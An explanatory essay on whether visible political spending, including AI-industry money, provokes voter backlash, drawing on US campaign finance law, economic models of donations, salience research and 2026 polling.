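# Does visible wealth in politics provoke a voter backlash, and would AI money provoke a stronger one?

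## What it means for political money to backfire

Political money backfires when it leaves the donor's side worse off than if the donor had spent nothing. This can happen when voters learn who is paying for a campaign and their resentment outweighs whatever the advertisements gained. A possible case is the April 2025 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. *Elon Musk defeated in Wisconsin Supreme Court race* (Riccardi and Beaumont, 2025) reports that Musk and groups tied to him put at least $21 million into the election, the other side campaigned against him by name, and his candidate lost. Much larger sums have followed. By early June 2026, the AI and cryptocurrency industries had put more than $321 million into their political committees for that year's elections, according to *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026), a bulletin of the Brennan Center, a law institute that favours fuller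 disclosure of donors.

### How money reaches a race, and what voters can learn about it

US federal law limits what a candidate's own campaign may accept. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that regulates campaign finance. A donation of that size is too small to make the donor an election issue. Donors may also give to a political action committee (PAC), which pools donations and passes them on. An individual may give a PAC up to $5,000 a year, and an established PAC may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. Corporations and unions may not give to federal candidates, but the FEC allows them to set up a PAC that collects from a limited group, which for a company is mainly its shareholders and managers.

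Super PACs made much larger gifts possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces them to two court rulings in 2010. In January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions may spend without limit on their own election advertising. Two months later, a federal appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the government could not cap gifts to a committee that only spends independently. A super PAC may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, but it may not give to a candidate. It pays for independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines as messages that expressly urge a vote for or against an identified candidate and that no campaign or party helped plan. If the committee coordinates with the campaign, the law treats the spending as a gift to the candidate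 and the ordinary limits apply.

Candidates and super PACs are less separate in practice than on paper. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, as Petry describes, Senator John Cornyn and his Republican challenger Ken Paxton each set up a joint fundraising committee that could split every donation between several recipients, including a friendly super PAC. The FEC made such arrangements legal in 2024. Voters therefore have some grounds for holding a candidate responsible for a super PAC's donors. Money can also reach candidates through political parties, and this became easier on 30 June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. An individual may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* notes that this money can now in effect pass to campaigns.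 The limits on coordination by individuals, PACs and super PACs remain, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination*.

Dark money is political spending by groups that do not disclose their donors, typically nonprofits and shell companies. It can be legal. The Brennan Center counted $1.9 billion of it in the 2024 federal races and thinks the true figure may be much higher, because some undisclosed spending cannot be reliably traced. A dark money group can buy advertisements itself or give to a super PAC. The super PAC must name its donors, but the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter enforcement, notes that a named donor may be a group that conceals its own backers. Such groups supplied 36 percent of the $49.4 million in funding for super PACs supporting three Texas Senate candidates, by Petry's count.

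A backlash depends on disclosure, the duty to report publicly who gave and who spent. The Supreme Court upheld that duty by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, committees must report their spending on a race within 48 hours once it reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours once it reaches $1,000 in the last weeks before the vote. Donors' names become public more slowly, in a committee's regular fundraising reports, and a committee that raises its money late enough can file after the election. A new super PAC spent $6.5 million in this way to support Representative Thomas Massie in his 2026 Kentucky primary, and voters could not look up its donors before they voted.

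Voters may also be unable to tell from an advertisement what business its funder is in. Petry found that in a 2026 New York congressional primary, super PACs backed by AI money paid for advertisements about immigration and health care that did not mention AI. The FEC's spending rules do not cover payments to social media influencers.

The FEC needs four commissioners to act, and in October 2026 it had two. According to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), FEC staff still published reports, but the agency had been unable to open an investigation or impose a fine since May 2025. It still lacked a quorum in mid-November, according to Greenwood's *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks* (2026). So a good deal of information about donors is public, but some of it is late and some never appears. Few voters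 read FEC filings, so a backlash usually depends on a reporter or a rival campaign telling them who the donor is.

### Four things called backlash

People use the word "backlash" for several different reactions, and evidence for one of them can be poor evidence for another.

A source penalty is the support that a candidate or message loses among people who learn who funded it. Voters may penalise the candidate because they conclude, for example, that she will owe the donor favours or that she shares the donor's aims. They may instead trust the advertisement less without thinking any worse of her. At most, this second reaction cancels the advertisement's effect, so it can waste the donor's money but cannot by itself make the money backfire. A penalty on the candidate can make it backfire, because she may end up with less support than if the advertisement had never run.

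Counter-mobilisation is the extra turnout, donations or volunteering that a donor's involvement provokes among opponents of the donor's candidate. People who already disliked the candidate become more likely to vote, or they send $20 to her opponent. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, so a survey that asks which candidate people prefer could miss it entirely.

New laws are the slowest reaction, and they can outlive the race that prompted them. Montana has the longest record of such laws. Its copper magnates, the "Copper Kings", dominated the state's politics until a 1912 act banned corporate spending on elections. The ban stood for a century, until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 2012 on the basis of *Citizens United*. In November 2026 Montanans passed Initiative 194, with about 65 percent in favour in the next morning's count (Thomas, 2026, *Montana Passes Trio of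 Ballot Issues*). The measure takes away the power of corporations and other "artificial persons" to spend on state elections, on the theory that a state decides what powers its corporations have.

The law firm Holtzman Vogel says in *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* that the initiative clearly conflicts with *Citizens United*, and opponents of a nearly identical Hawaiian law have already filed at least two federal lawsuits. Oregon organisers want a similar measure on the ballot in 2028, according to KTVQ's *Montana passes I-194 to limit corporate spending on elections*. Maine has tried capping contributions to super PACs instead, and a federal appeals court heard arguments over that cap in July 2026, according to Miller (2026) in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*.

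The Montana vote is good evidence that a large majority in a Republican-leaning state will vote to restrict corporate money when asked directly on a ballot. It is much weaker evidence that the same people would abandon their own party's candidate over a donor. Supporters of the measure did not have to give up anything they wanted, and although the state Republican Party opposed it, there was no organised campaign against it once it had qualified for the ballot. The measure applies to artificial persons, so it would not seem to cover a billionaire who spends in his own name.

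### Losing is not the same as backfiring

Cornyn and his allies massively outspent Paxton in the Texas Republican primary and runoff, and Paxton won. That doesn't show the money backfired, because Cornyn might have lost by more without it. Donors often give more when their side is in trouble, so expensive defeats would be common even if money always gained votes. On the Democratic side of the same contest, James Talarico massively outraised his opponent and won, but his win isn't evidence that the money helped, since donors also like to back a probable winner. Massie's defeat in Kentucky is more informative on one narrow point, because resentment of his super PAC's donors can hardly explain it. Those donors stayed out of the public record until after the vote.

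To tell whether political money backfired, researchers have to compare a race's result with what it would have been without the money. They can't observe that second result, so they estimate it by comparing similar races or by running experiments that randomly assign who learns about a donor. These experiments usually compare people who know who paid with people who don't, which measures the source penalty but not the overall effect of having the money in the race.

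A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let *g* be the percentage points of support that a campaign's advertisements gain among voters who do not know who paid, *c* the points it loses among those who find out, *p* the share who find out, and *m* the points that counter-mobilisation costs. The net effect of the money is then roughly

*g* − *pc* − *m*

and the money backfires when this is below zero. Take invented numbers: the advertisements gain 2 points, and learning about the donor costs 5. The source penalty is large. Yet if one voter in five finds out and opponents do not stir, the donor is still a point ahead. He breaks even when 40 percent of voters know. If counter-mobilisation costs him another point, the break-even share falls to 20 percent. A big penalty in a survey is therefore compatible with money that works well, provided that most voters never hear who paid,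 and a donor's real exposure depends heavily on how loudly the other side talks about him.

For the same reason, a donor's money can backfire unnoticed when the candidate wins. A candidate who wins by three points with the donor's help might have won by six without it.

### The ceiling argument, and two kinds of AI wealth

If visible wealth provokes voter resistance, and that resistance grows with spending, then someone with a vast fortune could lawfully buy some influence over elections, but past some point voters would push back enough to prevent them from buying control. That would reassure people who worry about great concentrations of wealth, and AI may produce very large ones.

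The argument needs several things to be true together. Voters have to find out about the money and care enough to act on it, often against their own party's candidate. The donor must also be unable to hide, or to buy influence without going through voters. This last condition looks doubtful. MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump, held $342 million in the spring of 2026 and had spent less than $2 million of it on the midterms. A subsidiary of the tobacco company Reynolds American gave the PAC $5 million on 30 April. Within two weeks, Petry reports, Trump had met the company's representatives and the Food and Drug Administration had issued guidance that opened the way for flavoured e-cigarettes. The sequence does not prove an exchange, but if money can buy influence this way, a backlash at the polls does little to limit it.

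"AI wealth" can mean two things in this argument. The first is AI-industry money, which is political spending by AI companies, their executives and their investors. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours light federal AI rules, has $125 million from donors who include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News. Public First Action, a network that favours stricter rules, has raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic. The term covers both networks despite their opposing aims. It also covers both company funds and executives' personal fortunes, which press accounts tend to conflate. Petry describes Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, as funded by OpenAI, while Scripps News names the company's president as a donor.

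AI-held money means funds whose use is decided by an AI system rather than by a person or company. Money is AI-held if a fund's AI system picks the candidates and the sums and no human reviews the choice, even if the money came from a business unrelated to AI. If a company asks a chatbot which candidates to support and its directors then sign the cheques, the money is the company's. The FEC's rules refer to individuals, corporations, unions and committees as donors. An AI system's money would presumably have to enter a race through one of these, and a voter who looked up the filing would see the legal holder's name but not that an AI system had made the decision.

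A "cap" on what such wealth can buy could mean three things. Returns may shrink, so that each further million gains fewer votes than the last but still gains some, which hardly restrains a donor who has enough millions. Returns may stop, so that money beyond a certain sum is wasted but the donor keeps the votes he has already gained. Or returns may turn negative, so that each further million loses votes. Even then, the spending can still gain votes overall. A donor who gains four points with his first $5 million and loses one with his next $5 million is still three points up, and his money has backfired only if further losses cancel the entire gain.

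Each of these describes a single race, but large donors rarely spend on only one. Scripps News counted 36 House and Senate contests in which money linked to Leading the Future had already paid for advertising before the November 2026 election. A donor who reaches the limit in one district can spend in another, unless voters there have also heard about him.

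## Why voters might discount or punish visible money

Whether voters turn against a candidate over a donor depends on what they take the donation to mean. Economists have modelled idealised voters who draw the right conclusion from everything they can see. These voters trust paid advertising less, but a candidate who takes the money still gets at least as many votes as she would have by refusing it. She would lose votes overall only because of something outside the models, such as a donor who misjudges the public or voters who resent the attempt to sway them.

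### Voters who suspect a bargain

A donor may not care who wins and want only favours from the winner, such as a subsidy or a lenient regulator. Ashworth explains in *Voters' Interests in Campaign Finance Regulation*, an essay on these models, that such a donor will give only if the value of the favour, multiplied by the candidate's chance of winning, exceeds the donation. A voter who understands this may learn from an advertisement's content that the candidate is good, but she will also infer from the fact that somebody paid for it that the candidate has probably promised something in return.

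Coate (2004), in *Pareto-Improving Campaign Finance Policy*, made assumptions favourable to private money. In his model, candidates use donations to tell voters the truth about their qualifications, and voters update their beliefs rationally. The donations come from interest groups, and candidates can offer them favours in return. Voters therefore give a well-advertised candidate credit for being qualified but mark her down for the favours they expect her to grant. The advertising still helps her, but less than it would if the money came without obligations. Coate concluded that limiting contributions and providing matching public funds can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, partly because smaller favours give voters less reason to distrust truthful advertising.

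*Campaign Advertising and Voter Welfare* (Prat 2002) studied advertisements with no useful content. An experiment cited in an earlier version of the paper (Prat 1999) makes this choice seem more reasonable. Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar showed campaign advertisements to more than 3,000 Los Angeles-area residents. The advertisements contained so little hard information that the researchers could make a version for each candidate by changing only the name. Seeing one of these advertisements still raised the sponsoring candidate's vote share by 5 percent.

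In Prat's model, all voters want a capable and honest candidate but disagree about policy. An interest group learns something about a candidate that voters cannot check, perhaps from meeting her in private. It then offers her money for advertising in return for a policy it wants, and she accepts or refuses. Before voting, the public sees her policy, how much she advertised and how she performed in the campaign, for instance in a televised debate.

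Voters can learn something about a candidate from the spending because a donor is more willing to fund a strong candidate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy is worth $10 million to the group. A strong candidate who advertises has a 60 percent chance of winning, so backing her is worth $6 million. A weak candidate who advertises equally has only a 30 percent chance, because she will probably do badly in the debate, so backing her is worth $3 million. A group that spends $3 million therefore gains nothing if its candidate is weak and $3 million if she is strong. Voters can correctly infer from a $3 million campaign that an insider thinks well of the candidate.

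The group can exploit this. Suppose that the typical voter values a strong candidate at 10 and a weak one at 4, and that backing a policy the voter dislikes lowers either score. If a strong candidate refuses the money, voters see no advertising and assume she is weak, so her score is 4. She will therefore accept any policy that lowers her score by up to 6 points. A group with extreme enough aims will demand a policy that lowers it by the full 6, which leaves her with the same chance of winning as if she had refused.

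Voters in this model see and understand both the policy and the spending, yet the donor still gets a policy that most of them dislike. They would be better off if the law banned the advertising. With equal numbers of strong and weak candidates and no way to tell them apart, the average candidate, offering the policy voters prefer, would be worth 7 to them. The strong candidate would also win more often against the same opponent, because voters would assume she had average ability. But she cannot get this result by refusing the money on her own, because while the advertising is legal, voters take refusal as a sign that a candidate is weak.

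In Prat's model, the most a donor can ask for depends on how much voters care about a candidate's ability, not on his wealth. If he demands a policy that would lose more than 6 points, the candidate refuses, however much he offers. This limits the policy that even a very rich donor can get from a race, but his spending up to that limit does not backfire.

Two of Prat's variations matter for very rich donors. In the first, the group can back both candidates in the same race. When it does, both have promised the same unwelcome policy, and voters cannot punish one without rewarding the other. In the second, candidates pay for advertising out of their own fortunes, which changes the results a great deal. A billionaire can afford the same campaign whether or not any insider thinks well of him, so voters may learn nothing from his spending.

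In Ashworth's own 2006 model, incumbents can raise money by promising smaller favours, because a promise from a likely winner is worth more to a donor. To raise $1 million, an incumbent with an 80 percent chance of winning has to promise a favour worth at least $1.25 million to the donor, while a challenger with a 20 percent chance has to promise one worth at least $5 million. Voters who know the odds will suspect larger favours behind each dollar of the challenger's advertising and discount it more heavily, so she may do better not to raise the money at all. The model again predicts a discount, but not that she loses votes by advertising, because she foresees the voters' reaction and doesn't advertise when it would hurt her.

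| Model | What voters know | What they infer from the advertising | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coate | True claims about qualifications, and that donors expect favours | The candidate is qualified but owes favours | Discount |
| Prat | Policies, amounts spent and public performance | An insider rates the candidate highly | The gain from taking the money shrinks, at worst to zero |
| Ashworth | The same bargain, and who is likely to win | A challenger has promised more for each dollar | Discount, heavier for challengers |

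In all three models, the candidate can refuse the money. A super PAC spends independently, so she cannot refuse its help even if she expects the donor's support to lose her votes. A well-informed donor would still hold back in that case, because he wants her to win. For his money to lose her more votes than it wins, he must have made a mistake, such as misjudging how much voters dislike him or expecting to stay anonymous.

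Under these models, naming a donor does not necessarily hurt the candidate. If a voter sees expensive advertising and already assumes that a special interest paid for it, she learns little from hearing which one. She should think less of the candidate only if the donor is worse than she assumed. If she suspected an oil company and learns it was a nurses' union, her opinion may improve.

Not every donor wants favours. *Political Competition with Campaign Contributions and Informative Advertising* (Coate, 2001) models donors who give because they share a candidate's views. A far-right donor gains nothing by advertising a far-right candidate to moderate voters. He does better to fund a moderate who leans right, because her advertisements can truthfully show that she is moderate, which helps her win. In this model, parties therefore have a reason to nominate moderates, and a ban on contributions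 would harm the typical voter. A backlash thus depends partly on whether voters think a donor wants favours or shares the candidate's views. A donor who campaigns openly for a policy that would also enrich his company could look like either.

### Do voters have reason to mark down large donations?

*Is Private Campaign Finance a Good Thing* (Prat, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) compared the donations that candidates received with how effective they were as legislators. Total donations were only weakly associated with effectiveness. Small contributions were strongly associated with greater effectiveness, and large contributions with lower effectiveness. Money from organisations was also associated with greater effectiveness, but money from individuals, parties or the candidates themselves was not. A voter who cared about effectiveness would therefore be right to think a little less of a candidate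 who relied on a few large contributions.

A 2008 test by Christoph Vanberg, described by Ashworth, found no sign that voters in House elections from 1990 to 2002 punished candidates for relying on large donations. Vanberg reasoned that if large donations went with qualities that voters dislike, candidates who relied on them should do worse than candidates with the same total spending and party strength who relied on small ones. The result is only weak evidence against a strong and general penalty for relying on big donors. Those elections came before super PACs, legal limits kept even the largest direct gifts small, and few voters would have known about them.

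### Business power and public attention

Political scientists who study business start from the observation that most people follow very few issues, whereas voters in the economists' models notice everything that bears on their choice. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Hostile takeovers, in which a company is bought against its managers' wishes, can lead to mass layoffs, so the rules matter to many people. But the public rarely paid attention to them, parties and legislatures were largely uninvolved, and managers generally got the rules they wanted. Culpepper summarizes the argument in the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

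Culpepper found that companies get less of the policy they want once many voters are watching, because politicians then have a reason to put voters first. He did not find that politicians lose votes when companies support them. A company can lose influence in this way without being any worse off than if it had never tried to influence policy.

Public attention does not guarantee that business will lose, either. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) reviews newer research, including work on several Swiss referendums. Swiss business lost votes on immigration and executive pay, but it was united on an inheritance tax and won that vote after persuading the press and the public that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. When companies disagree, business associations find it harder to control how the press frames an issue. AI companies' money is divided, because Leading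 the Future and Public First Action want opposite things from Congress, and each can afford to tell voters who pays for the other.

Governments still make private deals with business even though politics has become angrier. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while keeping its deals with German carmakers. Culpepper's explanation is that voters discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time and depend on the news media to learn what those issues are. He adds that this works only if people see the same news. A story about a donor that reaches only the other party's supporters may bring them out to vote, but it will not change many minds among people who support the donor's candidate.

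People also work to change how salient an issue is. *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues* (Bonardi and Keim, 2005) describes how activists can start a cascade, in which people take up a concern because others seem to know something about it, or because they fear looking bad if they don't. It also discusses how firms can prevent this. A summary of recent research by FAOS (2021), a Danish centre for the study of employment relations, also treats salience as something people create, and describes several strategies businesses use to keep an issue quiet. In New York, some super PACs that want lighter AI rules advertised about health care, which is an obvious way to keep AI out of the race.

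Scandals can undo that work quickly. Culpepper has since written *Billionaire Backlash* with Taeku Lee. Its cases include Cambridge Analytica in Britain and Samsung in South Korea, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, where Culpepper teaches. Karpf writes in *Book review billionaire backlash* that the scandals with the most force are those that do not fit existing party lines. A donor to one party's candidates is unlikely to cause such a scandal, because that party's voters have a reason to excuse him. A donor who funds both parties is easier for everyone to resent, although in a general election it is less clear whom they should vote against.

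### Resistance to being bought

In the economic models, money matters to voters only as evidence about the candidate. But people may also dislike attempts to influence them. Someone who enjoys an advertisement about a candidate's childhood may feel differently when she learns that a billionaire from another state paid $10 million to air it. She has learned nothing new about the candidate's character or policies, but she is less willing to give the candidate her vote because she has noticed someone trying to get it.

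A voter who notices the money behind a message might ignore the message, or she might move towards the other candidate to show that her vote cannot be bought. Psychologists call the second, stronger response reactance, the urge to do the opposite of what someone is pressing you to do. Of the two responses, only reactance would make the money itself lose votes.

If this account is right, the penalty should rise with the size and bluntness of the attempt, even when the donor plainly wants nothing for himself. The economic models give no reason to expect that, so an experiment could in principle distinguish between the two explanations. When voters learn about the donor may also matter. Martin (2012) distinguishes advertisements that inform voters from those that persuade them directly without adding to what they know. A voter who learns about the donor weeks later can easily revise a conclusion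 she reasoned her way to, but she may find it harder to get rid of a warm feeling whose origin she has forgotten.

### Adding up the gain and the loss

These explanations concern different parts of the sum set out earlier, in which the source penalty and counter-mobilisation (*m*) come off the gain from the spending (*g*). If *q* is the share of voters who learn the source and *p* is now the average drop in support among them, then

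net change = *g* − *q* × *p* − *m*

The formula is an illustration and does not come from any of the scholars above. The suspicion of favours and the resentment of being bought both relate to *p*, while Culpepper's work on public attention relates mainly to *q*.

Suppose the advertisements gain a candidate 1.5 points, her support drops by an average of 10 points among voters who learn the source of the money, and opponents do not mobilise. If 9 percent of voters learn the source, she loses 0.9 points overall and is still 0.6 points better off than without the advertisements. If 30 percent learn it, she loses 3 points and ends up 1.5 points worse off. She breaks even if 15 percent learn it (1.5 divided by 10).

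The formula yields a cap only if exposure grows with spending. Advertising usually has diminishing returns, since the fifth week of the same advertisement persuades fewer people than the first. A larger sum is also more likely to attract reporters and give the opponent a campaign theme. The invented figures below hold the drop at 10 points and counter-mobilisation at zero. The last column shows a donor who spends the same amounts but keeps the share of voters who know about him at 2 percent.

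| Spending | Gain from advertising | Share who learn the source | Net change | Net change if only 2% ever learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1.0 | 2% | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| $10 million | 1.5 | 9% | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| $20 million | 1.9 | 17% | +0.2 | +1.7 |
| $40 million | 2.1 | 30% | −0.9 | +1.9 |

The visible donor's spending helps his candidate most at $5 million. Each increase beyond that loses her votes, and by $40 million she would be better off without him. The unnoticed donor's spending keeps helping his candidate, though each increase helps less. Backlash therefore limits donors whom voters know about, and a donor who can hide his name or his purpose can spend past that limit. Later sections report how large the drop is in experiments and how much concealment helps.

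Some donors have no need to hide. If the average drop and the counter-mobilisation total less than the gain, the money helps even when every voter knows its source. With a gain of 1.5 points and no counter-mobilisation, the money still helps as long as the drop is smaller than 1.5 points. The drop could easily be that small when most voters will support their party's candidate regardless, or when enthusiasm among the donor's admirers offsets other people's dislike.

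Multiplying a survey's estimate of *p* by the share of voters who have heard of a donor would be a mistake, because the result could be too high or too low. An experimenter tells a random group of people who paid. In a real campaign, the people who find out are probably those who follow politics most closely, and many of them made up their minds long ago, so their average drop may be much smaller than the one in the survey. The drop can also be larger, because survey respondents are told about a donor once, while an opponent can repeat his name for months.

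A donor also has to choose his spending before he knows how much attention it will get. Suppose the $10 million donor has a four in five chance that only 9 percent of voters learn about him, and a one in five chance that 60 percent do because of a scandal. He would probably gain 0.6 points, but with a scandal he would lose 4.5. On average he loses about 0.4 points, so a cautious donor might hold back even though spending the money would usually help him.

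## What polls say about billionaires, corporate money and AI money

Most Americans think there is too much money in politics, whichever party they vote for. In a Politico poll from spring 2026, 72 percent agreed with that view and 5 percent disagreed, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. NationofChange's *Too much money, too little democracy* (2026) notes that the polling firm Public First worked with Politico on the survey. Agreement was 80 percent among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 77 percent among Donald Trump's voters. Since both figures are above 72 percent, people who voted for neither candidate, many of whom presumably did not vote at all, must have agreed less often.

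The parties differed more over billionaires. Overall, 61 percent thought billionaires have too much influence on US politics. The share was 75 percent among Harris voters and 55 percent among Trump voters. Elon Musk may explain part of that 20-point gap, because he had spent more than $250 million on Trump's 2024 campaign. Trump voters may well have thought of him when asked about billionaires, in which case party loyalty softened their answers even though they weren't choosing a candidate.

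In a Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 58 percent called billionaires' spending on campaigns bad for the country, according to PBS's *How the new class of billionaires solidified outsized political influence*. The Brennan Center's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,000 registered voters between 28 April and 6 May. Large majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw corruption as a major problem and backed limits on money in politics. CALÓ News describes a poll from late 2025, before most of the AI industry's election spending began, in which nearly seven in ten people said that technology and social media companies have too much political influence, including 76 percent of Democrats, 64 percent of independents and 61 percent of Republicans.

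Pew Research Center's *Money, power and the influence of ordinary people in American politics* (2023) reports that Americans "have long believed" that major donors and special interests have too much influence. In 2018, Pew reported that most Americans wanted to limit campaign spending. Still, the 100 wealthiest Americans spent more than $1 billion on federal elections in the 2024 campaign, according to a Washington Post count that PBS cites.

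The level of dislike that polls find also depends on how they word the question. In the Politico poll on money in politics, 67 percent thought there was too much special-interest money in elections. BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* reports that when Politico asked in April 2026 about the influence of special interest groups, only 41 percent said they had too much, while 23 percent thought the amount was about right and 12 percent thought it was too little. The wording could produce this 26-point gap without anyone changing their mind about donors. "Money" probably sounds worse than "influence", and people may think of groups they support when they hear "special interest groups".

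### Disliking the policy or disliking the money

For the April poll on AI and crypto, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,035 US adults online from 11 to 14 April and weighted the results by age, race, gender, geography and education. The margin of error was 2.2 points, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). Forty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, and 45 percent said cryptocurrency was not worth the risk as an investment. Two-thirds backed lawmakers who would either impose strict AI regulations or set broad principles for oversight.

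Politico also asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates backed by different groups. Respondents were less willing to support a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted tighter rules, BeInCrypto reports. Politico suggested that scepticism about the two industries could turn into a voter backlash if Americans grow fed up with the heavy spending.

The contests are weak evidence for that, because they varied what the group wanted. A respondent who favours strict AI rules has good reason to reject a candidate whose allies oppose them, even if she doesn't mind who pays for advertisements. Both kinds of candidate in this comparison had a group behind them, so a general dislike of outside money would have hurt both and left the gap between them unchanged. Respondents also showed more support for groups that advocate climate policy, which suggests they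 judged the groups by their aims.

A poll that compares two AI-funded candidates with different policies can miss the effect of the money. Suppose that 60 percent of people would back a candidate whose allies want strict AI rules, 40 percent would back one whose allies want loose rules, and AI-industry money lowers any candidate's support by 6 points. If both candidates have such money, their support falls to 54 and 34 percent. The pollster finds a gap of 20 points, the same as if nobody cared about the money. To measure the 6-point loss, the pollster would have to hold the policy fixed and vary the funder.

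Other polls confirm that policy alone can make a large difference to voters. Nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, polled Representative Jay Obernolte's California district. There, 43 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate who wanted to weaken the state's laws on catastrophic AI risks, and 53 percent said the same about a candidate who wanted to weaken protections on chatbots. As reported, none of these questions mentioned a donor.

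If voters dislike only the policy, AI companies could avoid the penalty by funding candidates who hold popular positions. Public First Action already does something like this when it supports candidates who want stricter rules. Such a penalty would limit what AI money could be used for without limiting how much a donor could spend.

### A poll that asked about AI money itself

Before the November 2026 election, Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio about AI money in campaigns. Its partner in the survey was Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that wants strong AI regulation. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that roughly three-quarters of voters said they would be less inclined to vote for someone who "receives funding from super PACs backed by AI companies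 or their executives". About three in five Republicans said the same.

| Poll | Respondents | What the question varied or mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, April 2026 | 2,035 US adults | What a candidate's backers want on AI | Less support if they want looser rules |
| Quinnipiac, autumn 2026 | US voters | The candidate's own AI policy | Nearly three-quarters more likely to back a supporter of stricter guardrails |
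| Tech Oversight, June 2026 | Residents of one California House district | The candidate's own AI policy | 43% or 53% less likely to back a candidate who would weaken state laws, depending on the law |
| Data for Progress, 2026 | Over 3,000 likely voters in three states | AI-industry funding | About three-quarters less likely to back a candidate who receives it |

The sponsor had a stake in the answer. Shaunna Thomas, the executive director of Guardrails Action, used the results to warn candidates that they seek the industry's support "at their own peril". A sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. The survey also asked whether AI could eventually threaten the survival of humanity, and about three in five people said it could. If respondents heard that question first, it may have made them more negative about AI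 companies' donations.

The phrase "receives funding" also suggests that the candidate accepted money, although a super PAC can advertise for her without her consent. Voters might be more forgiving of a candidate who never asked for the help, particularly if she told them so.

Around 85 percent of the poll's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms. About 72 percent were concerned about money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby whose election spending has become a major dispute among Democrats. Respondents were also more concerned about AI money than about money from Wall Street executives and cryptocurrency firms. A question that invites people to express concern will inflate the figure for every donor, but it should do so by roughly similar amounts, so the 13-point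 gap between AI and AIPAC is better evidence than the 85 percent. The gap suggests that voters in these states, at least when asked, dislike AI money more than other kinds.

National results are less clear on that point. *Who Americans Think is Influencing Politics* (Boudreau, 2026), a May 2026 report from Navigator Research, found that Americans saw oil and gas as having more influence over politics than other industries. The report covered perceptions of influence rather than election spending, so both rankings can be right.

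Voters who dislike AI money may still treat it mainly as a clue to policy. When they hear that AI companies support a candidate, they may guess that the candidate will go easy on those companies. That guess would be wrong about a candidate backed by Public First Action, a super PAC that Anthropic partly funds. The Data for Progress poll suggests that such a candidate would lose support because an AI company is behind the super PAC. The Quinnipiac poll suggests that she would gain support because she wants stricter guardrails. If the two polls describe similar voters, close to half of them must hold both views, since about three-quarters hold each one. Neither poll shows which view would matter more to them.

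### Few people had heard of the donors

Few Americans in April 2026 had heard of the groups doing the spending. Newsmax reports that only 9 percent of Americans in the Politico poll had heard of Leading the Future, although the group had raised $75.5 million by the end of March. Three percent had heard of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association, the gun-rights lobby.

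Fairshake's figure is more striking because the group was not new. In 2024, one of its affiliates spent more than $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Among people who follow campaigns, this was one of the best-known examples of outside spending. Some seventeen months later, about 60 of the 2,035 respondents recognised Fairshake's name. Ohioans may have been more aware of the spending than other Americans, but the affiliate was called Defend American Jobs, so even voters who remembered its advertisements would not necessarily have connected them with Fairshake.

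AI groups use similar names. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) lists Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission among the super PACs the AI industry has funded. One of their advertisements praised Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. Another quoted Trump's praise of Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. A viewer would learn nothing about AI companies from either advertisement.

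Name recognition is a rough guide to *q*, the share of voters who learn the source of the money. Voters may have heard of Leading the Future without knowing who funds it, or may have heard that "AI billionaires" are supporting their congressman without knowing the committee's name. The recognition levels also look too low, since only about half of respondents said they had heard of the NRA. The comparison between groups is more reliable, and five times as many respondents recognised the NRA as recognised Leading the Future.

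This makes one of Guardrails Action's claims hard to accept in full. Thomas said the AI industry had done in a few months what took AIPAC and the NRA years, meaning that its support had become a liability. Her poll supports the claim only for respondents who had just been told about the industry's role. The NRA's name can affect a race without such prompting because many voters already know the group and what it wants. AI super PACs might reach the same position if opponents attack them for long enough. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who favours AI regulation, told Politico that Democrats' best approach was to make the industry's spending an issue.

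### What "less likely to vote for" is worth in votes

Even if every voter found out, and three-quarters truthfully said they were less likely to support the candidate, she might lose very few votes. That answer doesn't measure how much less likely they are to support her, and many of the people who give it were never going to vote for her.

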